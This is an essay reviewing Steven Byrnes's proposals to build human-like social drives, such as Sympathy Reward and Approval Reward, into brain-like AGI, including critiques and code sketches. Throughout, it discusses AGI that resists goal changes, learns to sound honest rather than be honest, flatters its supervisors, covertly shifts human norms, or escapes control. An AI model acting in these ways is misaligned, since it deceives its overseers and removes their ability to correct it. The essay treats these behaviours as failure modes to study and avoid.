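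An AGI that wanted a universe of hedonium but was too proud to violate society's norms could also change those norms gradually until people accepted hedonium. Byrnes replies that an AGI could care about its long-term influence on the world too, in which case it could notice that it was gradually manipulating human culture, and disapprove. He now regards this failure as possible in practice but not inevitable in principle. That seems fair, but it means the plan depends on the AGI including its long-term influence in its self-image, and nobody knows how to ensure this.

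### What people find natural about motivation

In *6 reasons*, Byrnes tries to explain why researchers who expect AGI to be ruthless often sound absurd to everyone else. He lists six things that seem normal to people but would be strange in an agent with only consequentialist desires, and traces them all to Approval Reward. Most of them would be useful in an AGI.

An AGI with only consequentialist desires would resist anyone who tried to change its goals. People are more relaxed about such changes, and may even be proud of having grown. Byrnes thinks this is because we mostly want to have whatever desires our friends and idols would admire, and they often admire people who are open to change. An AGI with a similar drive for approval might let its programmers correct it. But he admits that Approval Reward also produces a desire to impress real people in the future, and an agent has reason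 to protect that desire like any other goal.

People distinguish between what they truly want and mere urges, such as wanting candy while wishing they didn't. In Byrnes's view, the wants they endorse come mostly from Approval Reward and the urges mostly from everything else. When people reflect on themselves, they may side with the wants they endorse and change their behaviour a lot. An AGI with Approval Reward could change even more, since it would probably have more ways to modify itself. This is a mixed blessing, because tests done before such reflection might be a poor guide to what the AGI would do afterwards.

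Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that if we are trying to help some creatures and they really dislike our way of helping, most people would say we should try something else. In the 2010s he hoped to build AGIs that would do only what their supervisors would want them to do. As Byrnes explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, such an AGI wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to. Byrnes warns that this "sounds much simpler than it is". Approval Reward could give an AGI a motive to defer to its supervisors, since their displeasure would be unpleasant for it. An AGI without such a drive would care about their objections only if those objections could affect its plans.

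An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor has to start studying chemistry years before she sees a patient. Byrnes thinks people in her position almost always keep going because of the approval they get, or imagine getting, at each step. Likewise, someone saving for a car may feel proud of saving and tell friends about it. If people need approval at every step, they will rarely carry out plans that begin with something shameful, however good the expected result. An AGI with the same need might not get past the first step of a plan to seize power.

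This is one of the weaker claims in the essay. A planner can evaluate an imagined outcome, so the saver might also be motivated by the pleasant thought of driving the car. Byrnes accepts that people sometimes pursue unpopular plans for their consequences. His example is earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job to donate the money. He says people unfamiliar with the idea tend to assume it is an excuse for wanting the job, and that it became more common once a community admired it.

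Most people are disturbed when someone treats others as mechanisms to figure out and exploit, like a car engine. That would be the obvious way for an agent without social drives to treat people.

### Why institutions hold

The remaining item on Byrnes's list is about society as a whole. Laws and checks on power need people to carry them out, and those people could conspire. Soldiers could use their weapons to exempt themselves from tax, and the officials who count votes could sell the result. It seems hopeless to Byrnes to design rules that would survive if everyone looked for such opportunities. He also notes that a good constitution doesn't make a corrupt, low-trust country work like Switzerland.

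He thinks societies work because something like 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms. They take pride in this and will spend their own time and money on punishing violators. If 99% of police officers and judges are honest, the honest ones have a chance of catching the rest. He expects 0% of AGIs to have such a motive unless programmers deliberately give it to them.

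The 99% is Byrnes's own estimate, and he cites no survey or experiment for it. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) describe laboratory games in which people often spend real money to punish someone anonymously for treating a third person badly. This fits Byrnes's claim that people enforce norms without expecting credit, but "often" is much weaker than 99%, and the behaviour alone doesn't show whether imagined approval motivates it.

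Approval may also be too weak to sustain cooperation by itself. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) reports that punishment works better over the long term, though some researchers have found that expressing disapproval works as well or better. Byrnes doesn't claim that disapproval is enough, since his norm-enforcers also punish. Still, if the 2024 result carries over to AGIs, a society of them would need real penalties as well as a shared wish to be liked.

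The comparison with human society has another weakness. Honest police officers can catch corrupt ones because the officers aren't all corrupt at once. A thousand copies of one AGI could share the same flaw, which would leave no honest majority among them.

### Where would enforcement come from?

A reader of Byrnes's work argued that Approval Reward can keep norm enforcement going but can't start it. If Ana knows that Ruth likes honesty, Ana can expect Ruth's approval for being honest. But she can expect approval for punishing liars only if she already knows that people who value honesty punish liars. In a world where nobody had ever punished anyone for breaking a norm, she would have no reason to begin. The reader added that sympathy for victims could explain the first punishments of harmful acts, but that people also punish harmless acts, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

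Byrnes replied with an explanation in two steps:

1. Conflicts arise for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Two sisters want different dinners and their parents must choose one. Each sister is making the other's evening worse, so one may start to see the other as an enemy, get angry and want to punish her.
2. Everyone notices that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, and so learns to treat anger as a sign of what someone values. If Ana now gets angry at a liar, Ruth will infer that Ana values honesty. Ana expects this, so getting angry feels good to her.

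The reader found this plausible, provided Byrnes can explain how someone comes to seem like an enemy, which he hasn't yet done. Other theories don't need that explanation. In the theory from Emotion Researcher, for example, the norm system itself includes a tendency to punish.

Byrnes's reply also creates a problem for his engineering plan. The anger in the first step comes from the spiteful half of his circuit, which he would prefer to leave out of an AGI. He argues that an AGI without spite could still oppose bullies, because it would sympathise with their victims and could plan how to protect them. Such sympathy would support norms against harming people, but not every norm a society might need. An AGI living among humans could learn that people punish norm-breakers, so the objection matters most for groups of AGIs with little human contact.

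### Whose approval would count?

Another reader pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch. We can see some of birds' preferences, but we don't regard birds as an audience. An AGI with Approval Reward might see humans the same way and care only about the opinions of other AGIs. It could then be proud, sociable and norm-following but still dangerous to people.

Byrnes's theory allows for this, because the strength of Approval Reward depends on whether the other person seems like a friend and how much seems to be at stake. He replied that the outcome would depend on settings in the AGI's code, some of which may have no counterpart in the brain. Programmers would have to work out what those settings should be and whether they would survive if the AGI modified itself or built a successor. The case for Approval Reward depends on this work, which remains to be done.

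The same reader saw an advantage in a drive that doesn't tie an AGI to particular values. We wouldn't want today's AGI to enforce the colonial values of the 1600s, and people in the future may reject some of ours. An AGI that cared about human approval could change its values as people changed theirs. But it could also follow a majority that endorsed something evil, or a small group powerful enough to decide whose approval it sought.

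## Do humans show that social instincts produce good agents?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives a short argument for looking to humans at all. If humans can do things that ultimately lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. If humans can't, "we're screwed no matter what". The argument has two premises:

1. If humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too.
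2. If humans can't, no other plan would work either.

Even if both premises are true, the word "can" means they show only that human-like AGIs have some chance of producing a good future, possibly a very small one. They don't show that we lose nothing by trying to build such AGIs. Byrnes doesn't claim much more than this. He thinks the scenario he is planning for would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

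Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as humans bringing about a good future. Suppose people would ruin the future if they followed their own motives, but could build a machine that lacks those motives and does much better. Then a plan very different from Byrnes's would work. He could reply that humans would have brought about the good future by building the machine, and that human-like AGIs could build it too. The premise would then hold, but the argument would give no reason to start with human-like AGIs, since people could build the better machine directly.

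The first premise also has a gap. Suppose humans and AGIs would both conclude, after long reflection, that they should look after their own kind and cooperate only with others strong enough to matter. A future run by humans could then be good for humans, while one run by equally human-like AGIs could be good only for the AGIs. This is possible because "human-like" can mean caring about humans or caring about one's own kind, which are the same in a person but could differ in an AGI.

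### How human is human enough?

Byrnes says in the comments on *Niceness is unnatural* that copying human drives exactly is almost certainly a very bad plan, because the drives may depend on a human body and a childhood in a human family.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares argues against the hope that AIs trained among other agents would become kind much as people did. He suggests that kindness presumably helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children. Caring about one's allies is one way to get this benefit, but a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read might work just as well.

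Even an AI that did take on other people's goals could do so in unfamiliar ways. It might have different limits to its patience, or be sensitive to different kinds of cheating. Soares also finds it plausible that people understand each other using the same machinery they use to understand themselves, which would make it easy for another person's pain to feel painful. An AI with a different design might have nothing that corresponds to pain, and so might never develop empathy.

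His last point is that an AI might reflect on its motives and notice that it is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to distant people or by getting rid of the kindness.

A simple model shows how much the evolution of kindness depended on circumstances. Suppose helping costs the helper c and gives the other individual b. If helpers meet other helpers with probability p, and non-helpers meet helpers with probability q, then the average payoffs are

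helper: pb − c

non-helper: qb

so helping spreads only if (p − q)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, p has to exceed q by more than a third. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* thinks this is the main explanation for human niceness, and credits it to books by Brian Skyrms. Because genes spread geographically, individuals with similar strategies tended to meet. The commenter doubts that this carries over to a powerful AI, which would have little reason to see its actions as correlated with ours. In the model, p and q would then be equal, and helping would never pay.

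Byrnes agrees that trying to evolve nice AGIs by blind search would be a bad idea. But the model explains only how social drives arose. People who have these drives will help a stranger they never expect to meet again. If engineers understood the drives, they could adapt them without repeating the evolution that produced them.

Another commenter on Soares's post, who had reviewed much of the work on shard theory (a research programme on how values form as an agent learns), similarly replied that if empathy depends on modelling others with the same circuits as oneself, then engineers have to build an AI that does so. This turns most of Soares's objections into a long list of requirements, but it doesn't address the risk that an AI's values could change as it reflects on them. The commenter suggested that an AI that already valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, would avoid changes that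 it could foresee would corrupt that value. But the commenter also thought it would be hard to make a value that secure, and Byrnes strongly agreed with Soares that reflection could go wrong.

### Genes and culture

If kindness comes mostly from innate drives, engineers might get it by building those drives. If it comes mostly from culture, they would also need to reproduce much of a human upbringing.

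Researchers usually separate genes from environment by comparing twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, a simple estimate of the genetic share of the differences between people is

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. If the correlations for helpfulness were 0.5 and 0.3, genes would account for 40% of the differences in helpfulness.

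I have invented these numbers, but real ones wouldn't settle the matter either.

Studies of differences among people who all grew up in human families can't show what the same genes would do in an agent without a childhood. If every child in a study learned to share from their parents, those lessons could be essential to sharing and still explain none of the differences in how much the children share.

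History is more informative. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes points out that people still have the same brain design as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa. If so, culture must explain most of the difference between societies that kept slaves and societies that abolished slavery, and the same innate drives are compatible with both.

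Culture also affects whose feelings people care about. Byrnes describes people who see bees as automatons until they read a blog post, or until their friends and idols start caring about bees. He traces this openness to culture to innate drives, while Heyes would give the drives a smaller role. On either view, an AGI with human-like drives could turn out humane or cruel depending on whom it learned from.

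Some critics go further and say that people adopt moral principles largely because doing so helps them get what they want in their society. If slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, for example, most people would probably come to believe that hurting animals is wrong. An AGI much stronger than the people around it might gain little from their rules and so have little reason to adopt them.

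### The range of human character

Some people with ordinary human brains are cruel. Althaus says in *David Althaus's Shortform* that he worries most about malevolent traits, such as sadism and spitefulness, and about fanatical ideologies. Byrnes would leave out the rewards for hurting and provoking enemies, which might prevent some of the cruelty. Leaving them out would do less to prevent fanaticism, since a fanatic can love his friends and take great pride in living up to their ideals.

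Moral conviction can do harm even in people who are neither sadists nor fanatics. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on how moral conviction biases thinking and damages relations between individuals and groups. Its two main examples are political polarization and the rejection of science and technology. Giving an AGI a stronger conscience would not obviously help with either problem.

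Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, has a more general worry. He calls morality "in large part a status game" and says people avoid discussing this because few want to admit they hold a moral view to gain status. He also thinks the vast majority of people don't care about working out what is right through careful philosophical reasoning. If he is correct, an AGI with human-like motives might become very good at winning moral admiration without ever asking whether its admirers' moral views were right.

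One reader complained that people who write about status this way never define it clearly, so it can explain anything. That is a fair criticism, but Dai's worry doesn't depend on the word "status", because Byrnes's theory also holds that people take pride in whatever their friends admire.

Byrnes's best reply is that he doesn't want to copy the average person. He tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would take pride in being honest and correct even when this annoyed people, and help work out what to do next. He admits that he may like the idea partly because he has a similar temperament.

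This answers much of the objection, but it leaves less evidence for the plan. The good that humanity has done came from many kinds of people who argued with each other and limited each other's mistakes. Nobody knows what a world run by agents with a single temperament would be like. Byrnes has also pointed out that people are generally happy to leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will choose, though he notes that they have never had an alternative. Children also grow up dependent on the adults they will replace, and an AGI might not.

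### Did evolution succeed?

Researchers also disagree about whether humans are an example of success or failure in giving an agent a goal. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an individual's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives it helps. People don't pursue this goal, as their use of contraception shows. Pessimists conclude that training an AI for one thing can easily produce an AI that wants another. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way we value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

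*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents status as a counterexample. The signs of status vary widely between cultures, from money to military success, yet people learn to recognise them and spend decades on careers that bring prestige.

After much criticism, the post's author called it badly written and made a narrower claim. Some people had argued that evolution could never give humans an abstract goal, only a liking for things close to the senses, such as the taste of sugar. Male sexual preferences fit this argument, since a man who finds a woman attractive stays attracted after learning she is infertile. The desire for status is a counterexample, because people seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. The author did not conclude that AI alignment is easy.

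Some readers saw forums, obscure hobbies and playing the hero in a computer game as cases of the status drive misfiring. A defender of the post replied that these still bring human status, even if outsiders don't respect it. But the defender also raised the harder problem that people may use the word "status" for whatever human genes led them to seek, which would make it unsurprising that they seek it. For example, learning that grooming is a sign of status in some primates did not make the defender want to be groomed.

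Another commenter argued that most people have a collection of motives loosely related to status, with no single goal behind them. The commenter added that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

Byrnes answers that evolution gave humans a response to feelings, Approval Reward, and learning then extended it from face-to-face meetings to similar situations such as online conversations. He calls this a trick that works for certain social things but not for arbitrary concepts such as genetic fitness. He also expects approval and status to diverge in some situations, for instance if people become addicted to flattering digital friends.

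If Byrnes is right, the example is encouraging only for goals closely tied to people's feelings. Engineers might be able to make an AGI care what people feel about it, but they couldn't use the same method to make it want "a good future". He agrees with the shard theorists that evolution is a bad analogy for training AGI, and instead compares a person's innate drives with what that person comes to want over a lifetime.

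### Could a less human AI be safer?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He accepts that alien motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals to extremes, but says that human-like motives with even small flaws could be dangerous in such an AI too. He would avoid building AIs of that kind. He is most confident about this approach for AIs of intermediate ability, which could help make later ones safe.

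Byrnes doubts that the most capable AIs could be so unambitious. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences needs a way to find the rare actions that succeed. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says the only two ways that work in practice are imitating people and searching for actions that bring about a desired future. The search tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Human social instincts counteract this tendency, and he thinks a powerful AGI would need something that does the same.

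A commenter on that essay asked why an AI couldn't imitate the way people invent things. People invent things without being ruthless, so a good enough imitation might include the effects of their social instincts, and nobody would need to reverse-engineer the instincts. Another critic suggested that AI built by imitation is closer to augmenting human brains than to building superintelligence. Byrnes was unsure of the critic's point but guessed that it was an argument against pausing work on language models.

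Byrnes answered the commenter with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. He thinks language models as he knew them in early 2026 could not build up new sciences there, as humanity did. They can imitate a person before or after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but he thinks they can't imitate the person's learning in a way that carries over to entirely new subjects. To keep making progress, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this choice would have to depend on results, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had absorbed from people.

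The commenter replied that this describes models that are bad at imitating humans, but doesn't show that imitation itself must fail. Byrnes's claim is partly a prediction about future technology, and nobody can run his experiment yet. If the commenter is right, humans could still be the best model for a safe AGI, but engineers might be able to copy people's good behaviour without understanding the drives behind it.

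## How would such drives be built into an AGI, and which would be left out?

Engineers who want to give an AGI Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward have to write them into its reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes lists three ingredients: concepts of human feelings that the reward function can read, a way to make the AGI use these concepts when it attends to people, and the innate reaction itself. A greatly simplified version of the code would be:

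```
if thinking_of_person(thought):
    feeling = read_feeling(thought)
    reward = reward + arousal(thought) * feeling
```

Here `thought` stands for whatever is active in the AGI's world model at that moment. The arithmetic in the last line is trivial, but the functions are hard to write because each one requires solving the symbol grounding problem.

### Reading feelings

Byrnes considers three ways to write `read_feeling`. One is to copy the brain by giving the AGI human-like emotions of its own and letting it learn concepts for them. A predictor would then connect each concept to the emotion it stands for, and could later read other people's feelings, as in Byrnes's theory of the human circuit. Engineers would have to program anger first, but they wouldn't have to search the world model for the concept of it.

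Another way is to use interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what the activity inside a network represents. The AGI would watch people for a long time, for example on YouTube. It would need some concept of anger to predict what they do next, and the engineers could find that concept and label it. Byrnes currently leans towards this method. However, the AGI keeps learning, so a pattern that represented distress when the engineers labelled it might later represent something else. The engineers could keep updating the labels indefinitely, but that has dangers too.

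Engineers could also try to code the concepts by hand. Listing anger, fear and joy is easy, but they would also have to specify that a slammed door or a one-word reply can be a sign of anger. Byrnes argues that an AGI has to learn such connections, so he guesses that hand-coding doesn't really make sense.

All three methods would be easier with a detailed model of how human emotions and moods work. Nobody has one, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon. He thinks a complete wiring map of a human brain might be enough to build one, but interpreting the map would take an enormous amount of work.

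### Using them on people

An AGI could have a good concept of worry but never apply it to the person it is dealing with. While negotiating a contract with Ruth, for example, it might think of her only as a source of counteroffers, so her worry would have no effect on its reward.

Byrnes would again copy the brain. Detectors for faces, voices and so on would direct the AGI's attention to Ruth, and its model of feelings would then briefly represent hers. He expects ordinary machine learning to be good enough for the detectors. He would also make it somewhat rewarding for the AGI to pay attention to people, as he thinks it is for humans. He says he can't think of any other plausible plan.

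### Training the reaction

The AGI also needs experiences that trigger the two rewards. Videos would work for Sympathy Reward, but not for Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is thinking about the AGI. It would therefore have to talk to people. For example, someone might give it a problem and say "great!" after watching it find the answer.

Engineers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval the AGI wants. Parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. This control would be useful if used carefully, but it would also let whoever runs the project make the AGI want only their approval.

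An AGI able to rewrite its own code could remove these drives. Byrnes thinks that if his plans work at all, the AGI would want to keep them, but he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

### Leaving out spite

Byrnes would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, which both depend on seeing someone as an enemy. The easy way to do this is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", which is why the code above has no such setting.

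In the earlier example of the stolen lunch, an enemy's displeasure was worth +0.4 to the office worker, so taking his lunch had a total value of +0.7. With the setting fixed at "friend", the owner's displeasure is worth −0.4 and the total is −0.1, so the worker leaves the lunch alone, whoever owns it.

However, leaving out an emotion could damage the AGI's empathy. If engineers copy the brain's method, the AGI learns to recognise other people's feelings from its own, so it might not recognise one it has never had. For instance, it might watch someone gloat over a rival's failure and not realise that he is enjoying himself. Byrnes suggests that engineers may have to include spite at a very low level, or only during training. Alternatively, they might avoid the problem by using interpretability tools to label the concepts.

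It is also unclear whether an AGI could be given friendliness without hostility. Byrnes suspects that separate groups of neurons produce the two, which would make it easier to copy only one. A commenter on *Notes* suspects that whatever produces friendliness also tends to produce hostility, and that the more capable a system became, the more it would resist attempts to separate them. A commenter on *Social drives 1* asked whether the setting between friendliness and hostility depends on how someone affects one's own status, so that even a close friend's success can turn them into a threat. If so, engineers would also have to deal with the AGI's concern for its status.

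An AGI that sees everyone as a friend could be easy to exploit. Byrnes points out that if you care about my feelings, I can manipulate you by faking them. People protect themselves partly by deciding that some people are not their friends. Such an AGI could still learn to recognize people who fake their feelings, but it would still want them to be happy.

Byrnes would also omit many other drives, including lust, play, loneliness and the drive to be feared. He sees no need for a separate drive to love humanity, since he thinks engineering it would involve much the same principles as engineering Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. When a reader asked about these omissions, he said he didn't feel strongly about them, but acknowledged that things like laughter and love might disappear from the future if an AGI with no connection to them ended up running the world.

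### Whose feelings count?

An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose feelings it cares about. If an AGI's circle is too small, it might be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria. If the circle is too large, the AGI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

*Social drives 1* describes five ways that human sympathy can fail to respond to someone's suffering. Fixing the setting at "friend" would prevent only one of them:

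| Why there is no sympathy, or too little | Would the "friend" setting prevent it? |
|---|---|
| I'm not thinking about the person | No |
| I'm thinking about them, but as an object or automaton | No |
| I see them as an enemy | Yes |
| They seem unimportant to me | No |
| I believe they are fine when they aren't | No |

Some of these failures are motivated, since sympathy also gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking about people's suffering. An AGI that couldn't easily help a million hungry people might find it more comfortable to think of them as statistics.

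Sympathy can also fade gradually. A commenter on *Notes* worried about an AGI that cares much less about people who are far away, geographically or ideologically, and so devotes itself to one country's security. If its concern fell with the square of distance, someone ten times as far away would count for 1/100 as much. If it fell with the fourth power, they would count for 1/10,000, and the AGI would let 9,999 distant people suffer to spare one person nearby.

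People also often make the opposite mistake. Byrnes's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Culture affects such reactions. Byrnes speculates that people in the Near East responded to realistic images as if they were alive until sometime around 1300–800 BC. This would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols.

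The worry that an AGI might care only about other AGIs' opinions applies to sympathy too. Byrnes's detectors would favour humans, because they respond to human faces and voices. But predictors extend the reaction to anything that seems similar to a human, which could include another AGI that talks fluently. If AGIs outnumbered people a hundred to one and each counted equally, nearly all of an AGI's sympathy would go to other AGIs. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on whether AGIs can suffer.

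Byrnes debated a related case, in which AGIs acquire social instincts by living with each other in a simulation. He thought it impossible to say in advance whether they would later treat humans as friends, outsiders or things. His opponent expected AGIs raised in simulations with realistic humans to recognise real ones, since people easily see minds in animals and inanimate objects. This is reasonable, but the same tendency that would make an AGI less likely to overlook humans would also make it more likely to worry about objects without minds, such as teddy bears.

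Byrnes's gut feeling is that an AGI should care specifically about people, and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He says people mostly do want this when they don't have to give anything up for it. That is a significant qualification, since treating farm animals better usually requires people to give something up.

### Two routes to pride

Engineers also need to influence which traits the AGI takes pride in. Bob, a proud wine connoisseur, may have developed that pride because people he admires love wine (the person-first route) or because he loved wine first (the desire-first route). Approval Reward, including reward from imagined approval, is enough to explain the person-first route.

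For the desire-first route, *Notes* suggests two ways that Bob's love of wine could turn into pride:

1. The subject excites Bob, so he starts to admire other people who are enthusiastic about it. They would approve of his own interest in wine, and this makes him proud of it.
2. Bob's own delight in wine affects his sense of what other people feel, so he finds it rewarding to share what he knows. Byrnes used to blame a false belief that others have the same tastes, which a smart AGI would soon correct. He now suspects some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, which might persist however much the AGI knew.

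Byrnes prefers the desire-first route because he expects the person-first one to teach an AGI to come across well. Suppose its supervisor, Hugh, approves of 100 answers that all sounded honest to him, though only 90 were. Sounding honest then predicts his approval better than being honest does. Engineers might try to stop this learning early, while the AGI still gets approval by good means. Byrnes doubts this would work, because an AGI learning to predict Hugh's reactions will quickly learn how its answers come across to him.

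On the desire-first route, Byrnes would start from a love of understanding. This isn't enough by itself, since any capable planner tries to avoid confusion that would get in the way of its other goals, and an agent that understands everything can still lie. But Byrnes thinks his own love of understanding developed into pride in being honest.

His other example is compassion. Everyone learns that it is good to have compassionate people around, and he thinks this leads many people to take pride in being compassionate themselves.

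This is weak evidence for a design. Many people love understanding things but aren't especially honest, so something else must also matter, and Byrnes hasn't identified it. He is also unsure whether the route requires an AGI to have human-like emotions. If it does, labelling concepts with interpretability tools may not be enough, and engineers would have to go back to programming emotions.

Byrnes admits that someone who knew all about algorithms but nothing about humans would never propose such a convoluted method. When he is pessimistic, he finds it terrifying to rely on a "Rube Goldberg plan" in an AGI that may gain unprecedented power and modify itself. When he is more optimistic, he takes the method as a sign that researchers have missed other useful ideas, and hopes that someone will find a simpler principle behind it.

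### The truth-seeking nerd

Byrnes's favourite design, the "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", is meant for a situation in which one group has already built a ruthless brain-like AGI and other groups are at most a year or two behind. A safe AGI that only cured cancer would not stop one of those groups from releasing a dangerous superintelligence, so Byrnes wants an AGI that will help people decide what to do about that threat.

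The AGI could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to understand the whole situation, including the technology and the geopolitics, and discuss the options with humans. Byrnes says that he does this himself, but that an AGI could do it much better and perhaps 100 times faster.

He compares this plan with three others. He argues that an AGI that just wanted to be a helpful assistant would tend towards flattery, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement. An AGI that dealt with the threat on its own would be more likely to succeed, but he expects it would escape human control, and the future would then depend on its values. An AGI could also work on a single engineering problem, but he can't think of one whose solution would be enough.

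One advantage of the truth-seeking design is that many people find it acceptable. Byrnes says the general idea of an AGI with human-like social instincts appeals even to some people who want AI to develop faster. But he expects that protecting the world from superintelligence will require something drastic and unpopular, and if the AGI says so, people may not believe it. It could earn their trust by making good forecasts or solving mathematical problems, but it could also be so persuasive that they believe it when it is wrong.

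The AGI would also have to care about the future the right amount. It would escape and act on its own if it cared too much, and work on the wrong questions if it cared too little. A reader asked how it would choose its questions, and suspected that humans choose theirs by subconsciously calculating what will bring them status. Byrnes replied that the AGI should have long-term goals, but should also enjoy figuring things out and take pride in its principles. He tentatively thinks the right balance is possible, since some people seem to have it.

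He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems even worse.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, proposes giving AI maternal instincts. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, according to Rogelberg's report on his August 2025 talk, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he doesn't think people can keep such machines subservient forever. He favors maternal instincts instead because a baby's control of its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

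Hinton also argues that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Byrnes similarly hopes that an AGI would keep its social drives. But an agent has the same reason to protect a badly designed instinct, so engineers might have only one chance to get it right.

Good mothers often overrule their babies, who don't know what is good for them, and most adults would not want an AI to treat them that way. In Byrnes's terms, a maternal instinct resembles a very strong Sympathy Reward, which he thinks would be dangerous without Approval Reward to restrain it. Mothers also tend to care far more about their own children than about other people's, so the moral circle problem would remain.

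The parent-child relationship doesn't always work in humans either. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* says evolution found something like a solution to the alignment problem in this special case. Its author, a father, says he would usually put his children's interests before his own, but that countless parents neglect or abuse their children. One superintelligence with the same failing might destroy a society that can survive many bad parents.

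Rogelberg mentions no method for producing a maternal instinct. Hinton describes the relationship he wants people to have with AI, but engineers would still need to write a reward function that leads to it.

### Other proposals, and the missing code

Some researchers would look for empathy inside the AI. *Self-other overlap* is the degree to which a network represents itself and others in similar ways. *Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* proposes that overlap nobody directly trained for could be one sign that alignment has worked. That condition makes sense because a network trained to show overlap might do so without being any kinder. But even genuine overlap wouldn't prove that an AI was kind. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that people also briefly simulate another's feelings when they enjoy a rival's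 suffering.

*Alignment is social* starts from the view that the basic problem of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. It criticises the usual approach to AI alignment of collecting individual preferences and trying to satisfy them. If this is right, a well-designed drive may be only part of what an AGI needs, since people's good behaviour also depends on the society around them.

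None of these proposals includes a reward function that engineers could use in a brain-like AGI. Byrnes says the same of his own work and admits that he has "no great plan for controlling AGI motivations at all".

A commenter on *Notes* argued that a simpler motive would do. Drawing on a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, the commenter suggested making AIs strongly averse to risk, whatever else they want. Suppose that an AI values x dollars at

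u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100).

A guaranteed $500 is then worth about 0.99 to the AI, while unlimited wealth is worth only 1. A 50% chance of taking over the world is worth at most 0.5, so the AI prefers the $500. Engineers could write this formula today without knowing anything about the hypothalamus, but they would still have to train an AI to act on it.

Byrnes replied that such an AI would also avoid risk when giving advice. If the AI earns its $500 only when people accept its plan, and they are certain to accept a flattering plan but only 70% likely to accept an honest one, the flattering plan is worth 0.99 to the AI and the honest one about 0.70. The commenter agreed that this was a flaw, but thought people could avoid it by letting the AI act without their approval. Byrnes answered that they would then have released an AI that doesn't share their values and no longer needs their money.

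Byrnes wants to study personality next to make progress on his own approach. He believes people differ partly because their innate drives have different strengths. If he could learn which strengths make someone care about the truth and which make someone tell people what they want to hear, engineers would have a better idea of how strong to make each drive in an AGI. One reader who had looked into the subject warned that there is little research connecting personality to genes or the brain, and that Byrnes might not find anything.

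## What happened when engineers gave artificial agents social drives?

Byrnes has no code for Approval Reward, but engineers have been giving machines simpler social drives since the 1990s. The early ones worked rather like thermostats. When a number drifted out of its normal range, the machine acted to bring it back. Later, researchers added social terms to the reward functions of learning agents and compared these agents with ones rewarded only for their own score.

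### A robot that gets lonely

In the late 1990s, Cynthia Breazeal of MIT built Kismet, a robot head with expressive ears and eyebrows. She modelled its relationship with people on that of an infant with its caretaker. As Breazeal (1998) explains in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, one of its drives was social. She computed each drive from a weighted sum,

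x = w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + b,

where the i's are inputs, the w's are positive or negative weights and b is a constant. As time passed, the social drive rose towards a state she called "lonely". Playing face to face with a person brought it down. If someone moved too much or came too close to the camera, it fell below its normal range and the robot became "asocial", which made it look displeased so that the person would back off.

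In the first tests, a person moved on-screen sliders to simulate what the cameras would see. In *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, Breazeal and Scassellati describe a later trial with working cameras, which lasted about 130 seconds. Kismet looked sad at first and searched for a face. After about 10 seconds it found the caregiver's face, wiggled its ears in greeting and began to play. When she moved out of view at about 28 seconds, it looked sad again and searched until she came back. These phases came from the interaction of the drives, the face detector and the caregiver's behaviour, and nobody had programmed them as a sequence.

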